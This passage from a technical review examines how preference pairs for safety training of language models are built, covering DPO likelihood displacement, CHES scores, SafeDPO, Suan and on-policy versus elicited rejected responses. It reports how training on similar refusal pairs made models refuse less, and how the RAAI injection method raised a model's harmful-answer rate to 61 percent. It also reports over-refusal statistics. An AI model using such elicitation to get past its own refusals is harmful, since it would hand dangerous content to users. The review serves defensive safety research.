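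A harmful answer from the dataset becomes less likely only if the chatbot produces something similar during reinforcement learning and the reward model has learned to give that kind of text a low score. No training step directly lowers the probability of the answer's exact words, but a badly chosen rejected response can still teach the reward model the wrong distinction, such as a preference for a certain style of refusal.

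## Crude and subtle rejected responses

Researchers disagree about whether crude or subtle rejected responses teach a model more, partly because "subtle" can describe several different properties of a pair.

### Three meanings of "subtle"

The harm in a rejected answer can be hard to notice. The rejected answer can also share most of its wording with the preferred one, or the model can represent the two in nearly the same way. A language model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden embedding, at each position in a text and uses it to predict the next token. Texts that the model treats alike tend to have embeddings that point in similar directions.

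| Property | Usual measure | Example for the shed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that is hard to notice | Safety scores from people or a judge model | A long warning about the law with a working method near the end |
| Close wording | Edit distance, the number of changes that turn one text into the other | "Ask your neighbour for the key" against "Ask your neighbour's child for the key" |
| Close representation | Inner product or cosine similarity of embeddings | "I can't help with that" against "Sorry, I won't explain how to break in" |

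Two responses often differ greatly in one of these properties but little in another. The two refusals in the last row share few words and neither is harmful, yet a model may represent them almost identically. In the middle row, one small change turns a sensible suggestion into a manipulative one. A result about one property may therefore not hold for the others, and most of the evidence concerns representation.

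### Why preferring "No" to "Never" can produce "Yes"

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known warning about similar pairs. It calls likelihood displacement benign if the lost probability goes to equally good answers, such as a reworded refusal, and catastrophic if it goes to answers with a very different or opposite meaning.

In their simplest experiment, each prompt contains a statement, and the model replies with a single token showing whether it agrees. They fine-tuned each model to give the chosen token, then ran DPO on one prompt, and repeated this with ten different prompts. The table gives the average probability of the chosen token before DPO and after its largest fall.

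| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | None listed |

In the last row, the two tokens are opposites, and the lost probability went to other spellings of "yes". The drop was larger than in any other row but was harmless. The meaning reversed only when the chosen and rejected tokens meant similar things.

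The last step of a language model's computation helps explain this. The model stores a vector $W_z$ for each token $z$ and scores the token by the inner product of that vector with the current hidden embedding. A DPO step on a one-token pair moves the hidden embedding in the direction $W_c - W_r$, the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the stored vectors stay fixed, the score of every token changes in proportion to

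$$\langle W_z,\; W_c - W_r \rangle$$

In a made-up example, each word has a vector with two entries, the first of which measures how negative the word is. "Never" is $(3, 0)$, "No" is $(2, 1)$ and "Yes" is $(-3, 1)$. Moving in the direction from "Never" to "No", $(-1, 1)$, changes the score of "Never" by −3, "No" by −1 and "Yes" by +4. "No" rises relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" rises far more, so moving away from the more negative of two negative words makes the whole reply less negative.

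### The CHES score

For answers with many tokens, Razin and colleagues derive a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $S_c$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $S_r$ the same sum for the rejected response. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle S_c, S_r \rangle - \lVert S_c \rVert^2$$

The score is the overlap between the summed embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses, minus the overlap of the chosen response's summed embedding with itself. A higher score means the pair is more similar and predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. The score has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition for gradient entanglement, but uses embeddings in place of gradients, so a developer can compute it with one pass through the data.

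The derivation assumes that training can adjust each hidden embedding freely, and it replaces varying coefficients with 1. Razin and colleagues therefore tested the CHES score on two general preference datasets. They ranked the pairs by score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking and trained a separate model on each group. On UltraFeedback, training on groups with higher scores always caused larger falls in the likelihood of the chosen responses, while training on groups with low scores made those responses more likely.

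Neither the edit distance between the two responses nor the inner product of their final embeddings predicted the falls. Similar wording is therefore a poor predictor of a fall in ordinary preference data. Yuan and colleagues found that shared wording made the fall steeper, but in artificial pairs that were identical except for a label.

Length also affects CHES. Embeddings from different responses nearly always have a positive inner product, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms and raises the score. A one-line refusal paired with a page of burglary instructions could therefore score high, even though the contrast in content is very crude.

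### Training a model to refuse can make it refuse less

Razin and colleagues then used DPO to train models to refuse unsafe prompts. They started with Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had some safety training, and took unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it became the chosen response. Otherwise, a general-purpose reward model picked between the two.

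Because the models already refused most of the prompts, more than 70 percent of the pairs contained two refusals. Training on the pairs had the opposite of the intended effect, lowering refusal rates on the training prompts from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama and from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma, with similar falls on held-out prompts. After training, the models complied with some prompts for which they had first written two refusals.

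Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so the main cause can't be that the reward model consistently scored milder refusals higher. Such a bias could have pushed the models towards compliance, much as preferring "No" to "Never" produced "Yes". Refusal rates also fell when the researchers trained only on pairs with two refusals, and when they trained only on pairs with two non-refusals, which suggests that the problem is the similarity of the responses.

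They compared three remedies:

- They kept only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, after adjusting for length. Refusal rates rose above their starting level. Keeping up to 15 percent gave similar results, but with larger shares the rates fell again.
- They kept all the pairs and added a supervised fine-tuning term on the chosen response. This prevented the fall but raised refusal rates less than filtering did.
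- They replaced the pairs with human-labelled responses from a varied set of other models. The chosen responses became more likely, and refusal rates did not fall.

The filtered set has at most a twentieth of the original pairs, so its smaller size could explain part of the improvement. However, training on less of the same data would explain a smaller fall in refusals, not the rise that occurred. The stronger reason for caution is that both responses in each harmful pair were of the same type, so the experiment does not show what happens when a developer pairs a safe answer with a subtly harmful one.

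Later papers give clearer evidence of displacement than of the loss of refusals. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that chosen and rejected responses both became less likely on average on held-out test data, so displacement is not limited to the examples a model trains on. In *Suan*, training Gemma-2 with DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF made the chosen responses much less likely, yet ASR on SORRY-Bench fell from 38.3 to 5.6 percent.

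The Suan models, by contrast, had no earlier safety training, and their developers used safety flags to pair safe answers with unsafe ones. Over-refusal on XSTest rose from 4.0 to 13.6 percent in the same Gemma model, which suggests that much of the displaced probability went to other refusals. Displacement is therefore a warning sign, but its effect on safety depends on which answers gain probability.

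### Other evidence for distinct pairs

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes pairs of responses that are nearly orthogonal in an embedding space as particularly effective for safety training with DPO. Orthogonal vectors have an inner product of zero, so this remark is about how the responses are represented, not how noticeable the harm is.

Im and Li, in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, offer a theoretical reason. In a simplified setting where only the last layer is trained, how fast the model learns depends on how distinguishable the embeddings are, and sufficiently distinct embeddings allow guarantees about what it learns. They also find that preference training makes embeddings more distinguishable and leaves the model more vulnerable to misalignment, so greater separation also has a drawback.

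Mislabelled data gives a more practical reason. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *REAL*, compared responses by the cosine similarity of their averaged embeddings, leaving out the prompt. From several answers to each Reddit post, they selected the most similar pair, the most dissimilar pair, a random pair or a pair representing two clusters of answers. They also ranked existing HH-RLHF pairs, including the harmlessness ones, by similarity. Models trained on dissimilar pairs had better margins on held-out data and a higher win rate in dialogue. The method could also save up to 65 percent of the annotators' work.

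The study's main explanation is that people more often mislabel pairs of similar answers. That fits HH-RLHF, where even expert readers often disagreed with the crowdworkers. Mislabeling matters much less if a developer deliberately inserts something dangerous into a safe answer, because the developer then knows which answer is worse. The tests didn't cover refusals or jailbreaks, so the study gives better guidance on spending an annotation budget than on resisting attacks.

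### The case for close pairs

The main worry about crude pairs is that a model can separate the two answers by style without learning anything about harm, a shortcut that Wang and colleagues and Curci and colleagues describe. A model can also separate them by topic. If the rejected answers all mention locks and the chosen ones never do, the model may learn to avoid locks.

Close pairs block these shortcuts. When two answers have the same length, tone and topic, the harmful detail is the only difference that consistently predicts the label. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that similar examples should help a model learn a more precise boundary. Geng and colleagues' experiment with section headings shows that a small difference can have a strong effect, but also that a model can go far beyond anything in the data.

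A clear contrast also doesn't guarantee that behaviour will change. One of the three failed DPO attempts in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* used about 28,400 pairs of harmless and harmful answers. The model was small and strongly inclined to comply, so the failure may be due more to that combination than to crude pairs in general.

None of these studies includes the most direct test of subtle harm. Such a test would train one model on pairs of a safe answer and a copy made harmful by changing one detail, train another on crude pairs, and compare how well the two models resist jailbreaks and how often they over-refuse. Without that test, the case for close pairs rests mainly on the weaknesses of crude ones.

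Razin and colleagues' remedy, which keeps only the pairs with the lowest CHES scores, would also tend to discard minimally edited pairs, even though the edit is what makes them informative. If two answers are nearly identical, $S_r$ is close to $S_c$, so the two terms in the CHES formula almost cancel and the score is near zero, while distinct answers of similar length usually score well below zero. A supervised term on the chosen answer may suit minimally edited pairs better, since it guards against displacement without discarding any pairs.

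### Difficulty depends on the model

A pair can also be called difficult when a model struggles to learn which answer should win. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, define a pair's learned step as the point in training after which its margin stays above 0.4. They found that different models, trained on different samples of the data, learned pairs in much the same order.

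Tracking the margin of every pair after every update takes a lot of compute, so they used a measure that takes less. They split the data in half at random, trained a model on each half and computed its DPO loss on the pairs it had not seen. They did this three times and averaged the three losses for each pair. The ranking by average loss closely matched the ranking by learned step, with correlations above 0.92 for all four models they checked.

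Training on only the easier half of the pairs in UltraFeedback improved win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 9 to 16 percent over ordinary DPO. The best share of the data to keep grew with model size. On a smaller dataset, it was 64 percent for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and 81 percent for one with 14 billion.

Gao and colleagues argue that the hard pairs exceed the model's capacity and are not simply mislabelled. When they reversed the labels of the hardest 40 percent, results did not improve. But many of those labels could still have been wrong, because reversing all of them helps only if most were wrong. If a third were wrong, the reversal would spoil twice as many pairs as it corrected.

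Gao and colleagues did not test safety, and a pair can be difficult without being subtle in any of the three senses above. Still, the dependence on model size may explain some of the disagreement between studies. A near-miss answer that is too difficult for a small model to learn from could be useful to a larger one. Nearly all the experiments here use models with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

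### Minimum gaps and length limits

Some developers avoid both extremes with simple rules. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, describe a family of Japanese and English models whose developers sampled four answers to each prompt from the model they were about to train. For safety prompts, a judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response, subject to three conditions:

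- The chosen answer had to score above 3.
- The two scores had to differ by at least 1.
- The longer answer could have at most 1.5 times as many tokens as the shorter one.

The score gap removes ties but still allows fairly subtle contrasts, such as a 5 against a 4. The length limit excludes the most familiar crude pair, a one-line refusal against a page of instructions. Together, the rules favour pairs of answers that have a similar form but differ in safety, which addresses the worry about shortcuts. They do not measure representation, so two refusals of similar length could still form a pair if the judge scored them differently.

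With these rules, Liu and colleagues obtained only 1,193 safety pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model, out of 154,561 pairs in all. The finished models scored between 3.58 and 3.70 out of 5 on a Japanese safety test, compared with 3.39 to 3.55 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. These scores reflect all of the training, including supervised safety examples, so we can't use them to isolate the effect of the pair rules.

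Developers of agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, have used a similar rule. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes pairs of agent outputs whose scores for safety, helpfulness or the average of the two had to differ by at least 2, with the stated aim of making the preference signal clearer. Both rules measure how clearly a judge distinguishes the answers, so they are closest to the first meaning of "subtle", harm that is hard to notice.

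### Pairs with two safe or two unsafe answers

The rules above don't cover pairs in which both answers are safe or both are harmful. In a dataset labelled for helpfulness, the chosen answer may also be the harmful one. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a safety flag for each answer to handle each case separately.

| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | What SafeDPO does |
|---|---|---|
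| Safe | Safe | Keeps the order |
| Safe | Unsafe | Keeps the order and adds a safety margin |
| Unsafe | Safe | Swaps the two and adds a safety margin |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Discards the pair |

The reason for discarding the last kind is that an ideal safe model would give neither answer, so ranking them serves no purpose. For pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, the loss becomes

$$L = -\log \sigma(m - \Delta)$$

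where $m$ is the usual DPO margin and $\Delta$ is a positive constant. The extra term keeps the push against the harmful answer strong for longer. With $\Delta = 5$, a pair's weight starts at 0.993 and falls to DPO's starting value of 0.5 only when the margin reaches 5.

Kim and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and tested several versions on XSTest, with GPT-5.1 as the judge.

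| Training | Unsafe prompts with a harmless answer | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, ordered by helpfulness | 14.5% | 0% |
| The same, keeping only pairs with a safe chosen answer | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| DPO, ordered by harmlessness | 81.5% | 4% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

The second row shows that safe chosen answers are not enough. SafeDPO mainly adds swapped pairs to that version, in which the rejected answer is harmful but annotators found it more helpful than the safe one. The safety margin matters less, since SafeDPO was already highly safe on the PKU test prompts with $\Delta = 0$, and adding the margin to other versions of DPO did not make them as safe. This suggests that the harmful answers most worth rejecting are the helpful ones. The comparison isn't exact, because the swapped pairs also make the dataset larger.

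SafeDPO keeps pairs in which both answers are safe. When the request is harmful, both answers can be refusals, and pairs like this damaged Razin and colleagues' models. SafeDPO shows no sign of similar damage, probably because PKU-SafeRLHF has many pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, whereas refusal pairs made up more than 70 percent of Razin and colleagues' data. The share of refusal pairs may matter more than whether the data contains any.

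Training with SafeDPO made the model's answers safer but less helpful. Human annotators gave them an average safety score of 0.943, up from 0.43 before preference training, while their helpfulness score fell from 0.868 to 0.499.

*Suan* proposes a different loss, which does not use the safety flags:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) + \tau\big) + \beta \sum_{y \in \{y_c,\, y_r\}} \log\cosh\!\left(\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

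The first term compares the current probabilities of the two answers without the reference model. The second pulls both probabilities towards their original values, which limits displacement. The constant $\tau$ reduces the weight on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. With $\tau = 1$, if the chosen answer's log-probability is 5 higher than the rejected one's, the pair has a weight of about 0.002, whereas DPO would start it at 0.5.

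A short refusal is usually far more probable than any particular page of instructions because it has fewer tokens. Many crude pairs will therefore have almost no influence on the first term, which mainly reflects pairs whose rejected response is about as likely as the chosen one, or more likely.

The table averages the results for the eight models in the Suan experiments, all trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. Lower is better except in the last column, where a judge model scored helpfulness from 1 to 5.

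| Training | ASR, SORRY-Bench | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 39.3% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.3 |
| DPO | 4.1% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.9 |
| SafeDPO | 4.3% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 3.2 |
| Suan | 10.1% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.4 |

Suan's average ASR is more than twice that of DPO or SafeDPO, although the paper claims superior safety. Its real advantage is far fewer needless refusals and better answers, in exchange for some of the resistance to attacks that those methods provide. The comparison also somewhat favours Suan, because its developers tuned its settings on three of the evaluation benchmarks and used published defaults for the other methods.

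Suan's developers say the method needs no data filtering, but in their experiments they appear to have used the safety flags to build pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. If both answers in a pair were harmful, the loss would still make one more likely relative to the other, and only the second term would limit the change. A developer with unsorted data would probably still benefit from removing such pairs first.

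## Rejected responses from the model itself, from other models, or elicited on purpose

The usual argument for on-policy rejected responses is that training should correct the mistakes a model actually makes. If a model would almost never write a particular set of instructions for forcing a lock, making those instructions even less likely does little by itself to change its behaviour. But a model that already refuses most harmful requests produces few harmful responses to train against, so developers have to get them from other models or elicit them on purpose.

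### Seven ways to build pairs for the same prompts

Wang and colleagues compared response sources directly. They took six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and fine-tuned each on 50,000 general and 50,000 safety examples. They then built preference pairs for the same 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts in seven ways and trained a separate copy of each model on each set, using DPO with $\beta = 0.1$. GPT-4o judged the trained models' responses to 100 AdvBench prompts. The table gives the ASR for three of the models and the average for all six.

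| Chosen response | Rejected response | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Qwen2.5-7B | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-chosen answer from the dataset | Model's own | 64% | 56% | 68% | 56.5% |
| Larger open models | Model's own | 50% | 62% | 68% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | Model's own | 56% | 52% | 66% | 53.8% |
| Best answer from the six models | Worst answer from the six models | 26% | 17% | 40% | 28.3% |
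| Human-chosen answer from the dataset | Human-rejected answer from the dataset | 27% | 25% | 41% | 25.7% |
| Best answer from eleven models | Worst answer from eleven models | 30% | 5% | 39% | 22.2% |
| Model's own best | Model's own worst | 16% | 3% | 29% | 14.3% |

A reward model picked the best and worst answers. The pool of eleven consisted of the six models, GPT-4o and four larger open models. Each of the six models had its lowest attack success rate (ASR) when trained on pairs it had written entirely by itself, and these pairs also did best when the researchers repeated the experiment with HH-RLHF prompts. The source of the pairs made almost no difference to general ability in separate runs on UltraFeedback prompts, where each model's average score on five general benchmarks varied by no more than about two points.

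### Separability and the training loss

Wang and colleagues blame the style shortcut, arguing that GPT-4o's answers are so easy to tell from the model's own that the training loss collapses before the model becomes safe. When the model generates both responses in a pair, the loss starts high and falls slowly.

The DPO loss suggests how this could happen. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, treat the margin as approximately the sum of two parts:

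$$m \approx m_{\text{content}} + m_{\text{style}}$$

Suppose the model learns to prefer GPT-4o's phrasing to its own, and this alone brings the margin to 4. The pair then has almost no influence on training, even though the model has learned nothing about which content is harmful.

In theory, training on such pairs should still end well. If the rejected answers are ordinary samples from the reference model, then $\pi_r = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the formula that Pan and colleagues derive for the DPO optimum becomes

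$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_c(y \mid x)^{1/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1 - 1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, this optimum is $\pi_c$, so the model would copy the source of the chosen answers. With $\beta = 0.1$, it would exaggerate the differences between that source and the original model. A model trained with GPT-4o's answers as chosen and its own samples as rejected should therefore exaggerate GPT-4o's distinctive traits, including its refusals. That did not happen, which suggests that the runs stopped learning far from this optimum.

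Wang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell chosen from rejected responses in each dataset, then compared its loss with the attack success rate (ASR) of the model trained on that dataset. ASR was lowest when the responses were moderately separable, and higher when they were very easy or very hard to separate. The researchers suggest that when the classifier can barely distinguish the responses, the difference in safety may be too small or the labels inconsistent. This is only a correlation, and the datasets also differ in who wrote the responses and how they were ranked. A test of the explanation would have to vary separability while keeping the sources fixed.

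They tested three shortcuts, using the pairs that combine human-chosen answers with the model's own. The starting attack success rate of 51 percent matches the figure for Llama-2-7B.

| Change to the pairs | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Equal average length for chosen and rejected answers | 49% |
| Stray formatting removed | 60% |
| Equal relevance scores within each pair | 53% |

None of these changes brought the ASR close to the 10 percent that Llama-2-7B reached with self-generated pairs. But each control removed only one feature, so a model could still use the other two or a difference in wording that none of the controls covers.

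### A mismatch between sources

The rejected answers come from the model itself in the three worst conditions and in the best one. These conditions differ only in the source of the chosen answers, so comparing them can't show that off-policy rejected text is harmful or that rejected answers should be on-policy.

The two conditions that use human-chosen answers are more informative because they come closest to varying only the rejected response. The model's own (on-policy) rejected answers did much worse than the dataset's, raising ASR by 27 to 37 points in all six models.

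At least two things could explain this. Alpaca models wrote both answers in the original PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, so replacing one with the model's own answer creates a mismatch in style. Also, annotators had compared the two original answers, but nobody confirmed that the replacement was worse than the one they preferred. The models that wrote the replacements had already trained on 50,000 safety examples, so many of their answers were probably reasonable refusals. Using those as rejected responses teaches the model to refuse less.

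All three of the worst conditions have this second problem. They label the model's own answer as rejected without ranking it, while in the other four, a reward model or a person compared the answers. Wang and colleagues describe versions of the GPT-4o and larger-model conditions in which a reward model picks the best and worst answers, but their full table of safety results has no figures for them. Those figures would have helped separate the effects of mismatched sources and unchecked labels.

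Yamamoto and Kawahara studied factual knowledge, not safety, but their experiments show how much damage unchecked labels can do. They first trained a model on text about a set of stories, then used DPO to help it recall what it had learned. They used reference answers as the chosen responses and the model's own answers as the rejected ones. About two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct, so DPO was training the model away from correct answers because their wording differed from the reference.

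Their remedy is to reverse the label on pairs whose rejected answer is correct. If a share $p$ of the pairs has a wrong rejected answer, each reversed pair gets the weight

$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $p = 1/3$, the weight is 0.5. Two thirds of the pairs at half weight and one third at full weight then push the style equally hard in opposite directions, so the style signals cancel at the start of training, leaving the factual difference.

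On a multiple-choice test about the stories, the model scored 56.2 percent before preference training. At the same learning rate, ordinary DPO reached 56.0 percent at its best checkpoint, a version of DPO that corrects for length reached 57.3 percent, and reversing the labels reached 59.2 percent. The length correction recovered only part of the possible gain, much as equalising length did little for Wang and colleagues. Results varied with the random seed by about 1.75 points, so the smaller differences could be noise. The differences were much clearer on a second test, about facts that change over time, where accuracy fell from 88.5 to 73.8 percent with ordinary DPO and rose to 98.2 percent with reversed labels.

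None of the seven conditions pairs the model's own chosen answer with a rejected answer from elsewhere, which would directly test off-policy rejected responses. Duan and colleagues came close to this test by pairing self-generated chosen answers with human-labelled rejected ones from PKU's safety data, and they found a large fall in harmfulness. But they were training Alpaca-7B, and Alpaca models wrote much of that data, so the rejected answers were close to on-policy.

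Results from the pool of eleven models suggest indirectly that off-policy rejected text is much less harmful than drawing chosen and rejected answers from systematically different sources. Both answers can come from any model in the pool, so the source is a weaker clue to the label. Most of the rejected text is probably off-policy, yet the average ASR was only 8 points higher than with self-generated pairs, compared with about 40 points higher for the mismatched conditions.

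### How precise the ASRs are

If a model's observed ASR on 100 prompts is $p$, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{100}}$$

or about 5 percentage points when $p$ is near one half. The table gives the difference between two conditions and an approximate 95 percent margin of error, treating the two sets of responses as independent.

| Model | GPT-4o chosen minus self-generated | Eleven-model pool minus self-generated |
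|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 ± 12 points | 14 ± 12 points |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 49 ± 10 points | 2 ± 5 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37 ± 13 points | 10 ± 13 points |

Sampling error can't explain the advantage of self-generated pairs over GPT-4o pairs. Their advantage over the pool is much less certain. It appears in all six models but is within the margin of error for four of them. The margins of error for the shortcut controls are about 14 points, so even the rise from 51 to 60 percent could be due to chance.

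Both models in each comparison answered the same prompts, so a paired analysis could give narrower margins. But these figures leave out variation between training runs, and AdvBench contains many near-duplicate requests, so 100 of its prompts carry less information than 100 distinct ones would. The prompts also seem to be plain requests with no jailbreak added, so the results are better evidence about ordinary refusal than about resistance to a determined attacker.

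Wang and colleagues also report ASR from a keyword search, which often differs widely from the ASR based on GPT-4o's scores. For Mistral-7B-v0.3 trained on its own pairs, the ASR was 3 percent by GPT-4o's scores and 68 percent by keyword search. The model's average GPT-4o score was 1.30 out of 5. If 3 percent of the responses scored 5, the rest must have averaged about 1.19, so GPT-4o rated nearly all of them harmless even though most contained no stock refusal phrase.

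The eleven-model pool did better than self-generated pairs in five models and tied in the sixth when responses were scored by keyword search. Its advantage probably reflects wording, because the pool includes models that refuse in familiar phrases, and their answers often become the chosen ones. GPT-4o's scores are more believable, but a low score does not distinguish a clear refusal from an irrelevant or garbled reply. High scores can also be misleading. One response that received a 5 lists what a script for exploiting software flaws should be able to do, but includes no code. StrongREJECT's rubric would probably score that response much lower because it lacks specifics.

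The study's safety table has no results from before DPO, so it is unclear whether the GPT-4o pairs made the models less safe or just failed to improve them. The study also doesn't test for over-refusal. Its general benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, which a model can pass while refusing harmless requests. A model that refuses nearly everything would also have a very low ASR, so the 1 percent that one Mistral model reached could reflect over-refusal.

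### On-policy pairs help some models more than others

Results on general helpfulness are also mixed. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained models on UltraFeedback prompts in two rounds. In each round, both answers in each pair came either from the model being trained or from UltraFeedback's existing collection, and the same preference model labelled all the pairs. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

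| Training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Outside pairs | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own pairs | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Outside pairs, then outside pairs | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Outside pairs, then own pairs | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own pairs, then own pairs | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama-3, which had already been through extensive preference training, learned more from its own answers in both rounds. Phi-2 learned more from outside answers, although neither source helped much. Zephyr needed outside answers in the first round and its own answers in the second. Its final score was 33.3 with that order and 22.2 with the reverse.

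Sun and colleagues propose that training has two stages. In the first, the model has learned little about what people prefer and needs varied examples, which its own samples don't supply. In the second, its samples are good enough that the quality of the examples matters more. To test whether the source of the answers could explain their results, they also trained Zephyr on pairs sampled from Llama-3, which were better on average but less varied than the UltraFeedback pairs. In the first round, training on the Llama-3 pairs gave a score of 13.5, no better than training on Zephyr's own. After a round on UltraFeedback pairs, the Llama-3 pairs raised the score to 29.3, compared with 23.8 for a second round on UltraFeedback. Llama-3's answers are off-policy for Zephyr in both cases, so being off-policy can't explain why they worked poorly in one round and well in the other.

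They also offer a test of which stage a model has reached that takes little compute. The preference model compares the model's own answers with the outside answers to the same prompts, and whichever source wins more often should be the better training data. The test predicted the better source in most cases. It failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own pairs, when it predicted that another round on its own pairs would work better than outside pairs, but the outside pairs worked better.

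These experiments changed the source of the chosen and rejected answers together, so they do not isolate the effect of the rejected answer, and AlpacaEval does not test safety. The two-stage account still suggests a limit on Wang and colleagues' finding. They fine-tuned every model on 50,000 safety examples before DPO, so each could already produce some good refusals to use as chosen answers. A model that almost always complies has no such refusals to sample, and its best response to a harmful request may only be less harmful than the others.

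### Human-written and self-generated refusals

The mismatch also appears in *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes two ways of building safety pairs for Index-1.9B-Chat, a 1.9-billion-parameter language model from the video company Bilibili. Both used the same rejected answer, the fine-tuned model's ordinary response to an unsafe request. The chosen answer was either a refusal from a human-written collection or one the model wrote when instructed to refuse.

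They adopted the self-generated refusals. The human-written ones, they report, raised the refusal rate too far and made the model forget earlier abilities. They attribute this to high perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Training towards high-perplexity text changes a model's parameters more, because unlikely tokens produce larger gradients.

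The example pair in the report suggests another explanation. Both responses refuse a request for instructions on making a computer virus. The human-written refusal is an apology and an offer to help with something else. It would fit any prompt, so training a model to prefer it could easily encourage refusals of harmless requests. In the self-generated refusal, the model names the request and says it won't give steps for it. A human-written refusal that was equally specific might therefore have worked well too.

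Li and colleagues give no figures for the refusal rate or the forgetting, so the size of the effect is unknown. Like Wang and colleagues, they still had problems when they used the model's own answers as rejected responses but took the chosen answers from somewhere else.

### Why developers elicit harmful answers

The best recipe in Wang and colleagues' study depends on the model still producing some harmful answers, which are harder to get as safety training improves. Chae, Jin and Kim (2025), in *From Threat to Tool*, measured how often three safety-trained models gave harmful answers to plain requests, averaged over four benchmarks and four judges. The rate was 26.8 percent for Mistral-7B-Instruct, 4.7 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 2.2 percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

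At a rate of 2.2 percent, a developer who samples eight answers to a prompt has about a 16 percent chance of getting at least one harmful answer:

$$1 - (1 - 0.022)^8 \approx 0.16$$

Even this is probably optimistic, because it assumes that every prompt is equally likely to elicit a harmful answer. In practice the harmful answers tend to come from a few prompts, and for most of the others all eight samples will be refusals. A reward model will still rank them, which produces pairs where both responses are refusals. Razin and colleagues' experiment showed that training on many such pairs, which are often too similar by the CHES score, can make a model refuse less.

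This helps reconcile that experiment with Wang and colleagues' results. Both used self-generated pairs, but Razin and colleagues started with models that already refused most of the prompts. On-policy pairs seem to work when a model's samples include both safe and harmful answers, and to become risky when nearly all the samples are refusals.

A developer could take harmful answers from a less safe model, but then every rejected answer would come from a different model than the chosen ones. With elicitation, the same model writes both a safe answer and a clearly harmful one, so the two share more of its vocabulary and habits. An elicited answer is not strictly on-policy, since the model would rarely write it in response to the plain prompt. The elicitation method can also leave traces, such as a recurring odd phrase, that reveal which answer is the rejected one.

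### Pairing refusals with elicited answers

Chae and colleagues developed Refusal-Aware Adaptive Injection (RAAI), a method that needs no further training of the model. It raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average rate of harmful answers from 2.2 to 61.0 percent. They took 2,000 harmful prompts from HH-RLHF and paired the ordinary refusal to each with an elicited harmful answer. They then kept only the pairs in which a safety classifier judged the chosen answer safe and the rejected one unsafe. The worst conditions in Wang and colleagues' study lacked this check on the labels.

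For training they used SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model and divides each log-probability by the length of the response:

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{T_c}\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{T_r}\log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $T_c$ and $T_r$ are the numbers of tokens in the chosen and rejected answers, and $\gamma$ is a target margin. Refusals are usually shorter than elicited answers, so without the division by token count, the longer answer would dominate the comparison.

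Chae and colleagues compared RAAI with three existing ways of eliciting harmful responses. The chosen response was always an ordinary refusal, so this is one of the few experiments that mainly varies the rejected response. The table gives the share of harmful responses after training, as judged by StrongREJECT. "New benchmarks" is the average over JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench, three sets of harmful prompts not used in training.

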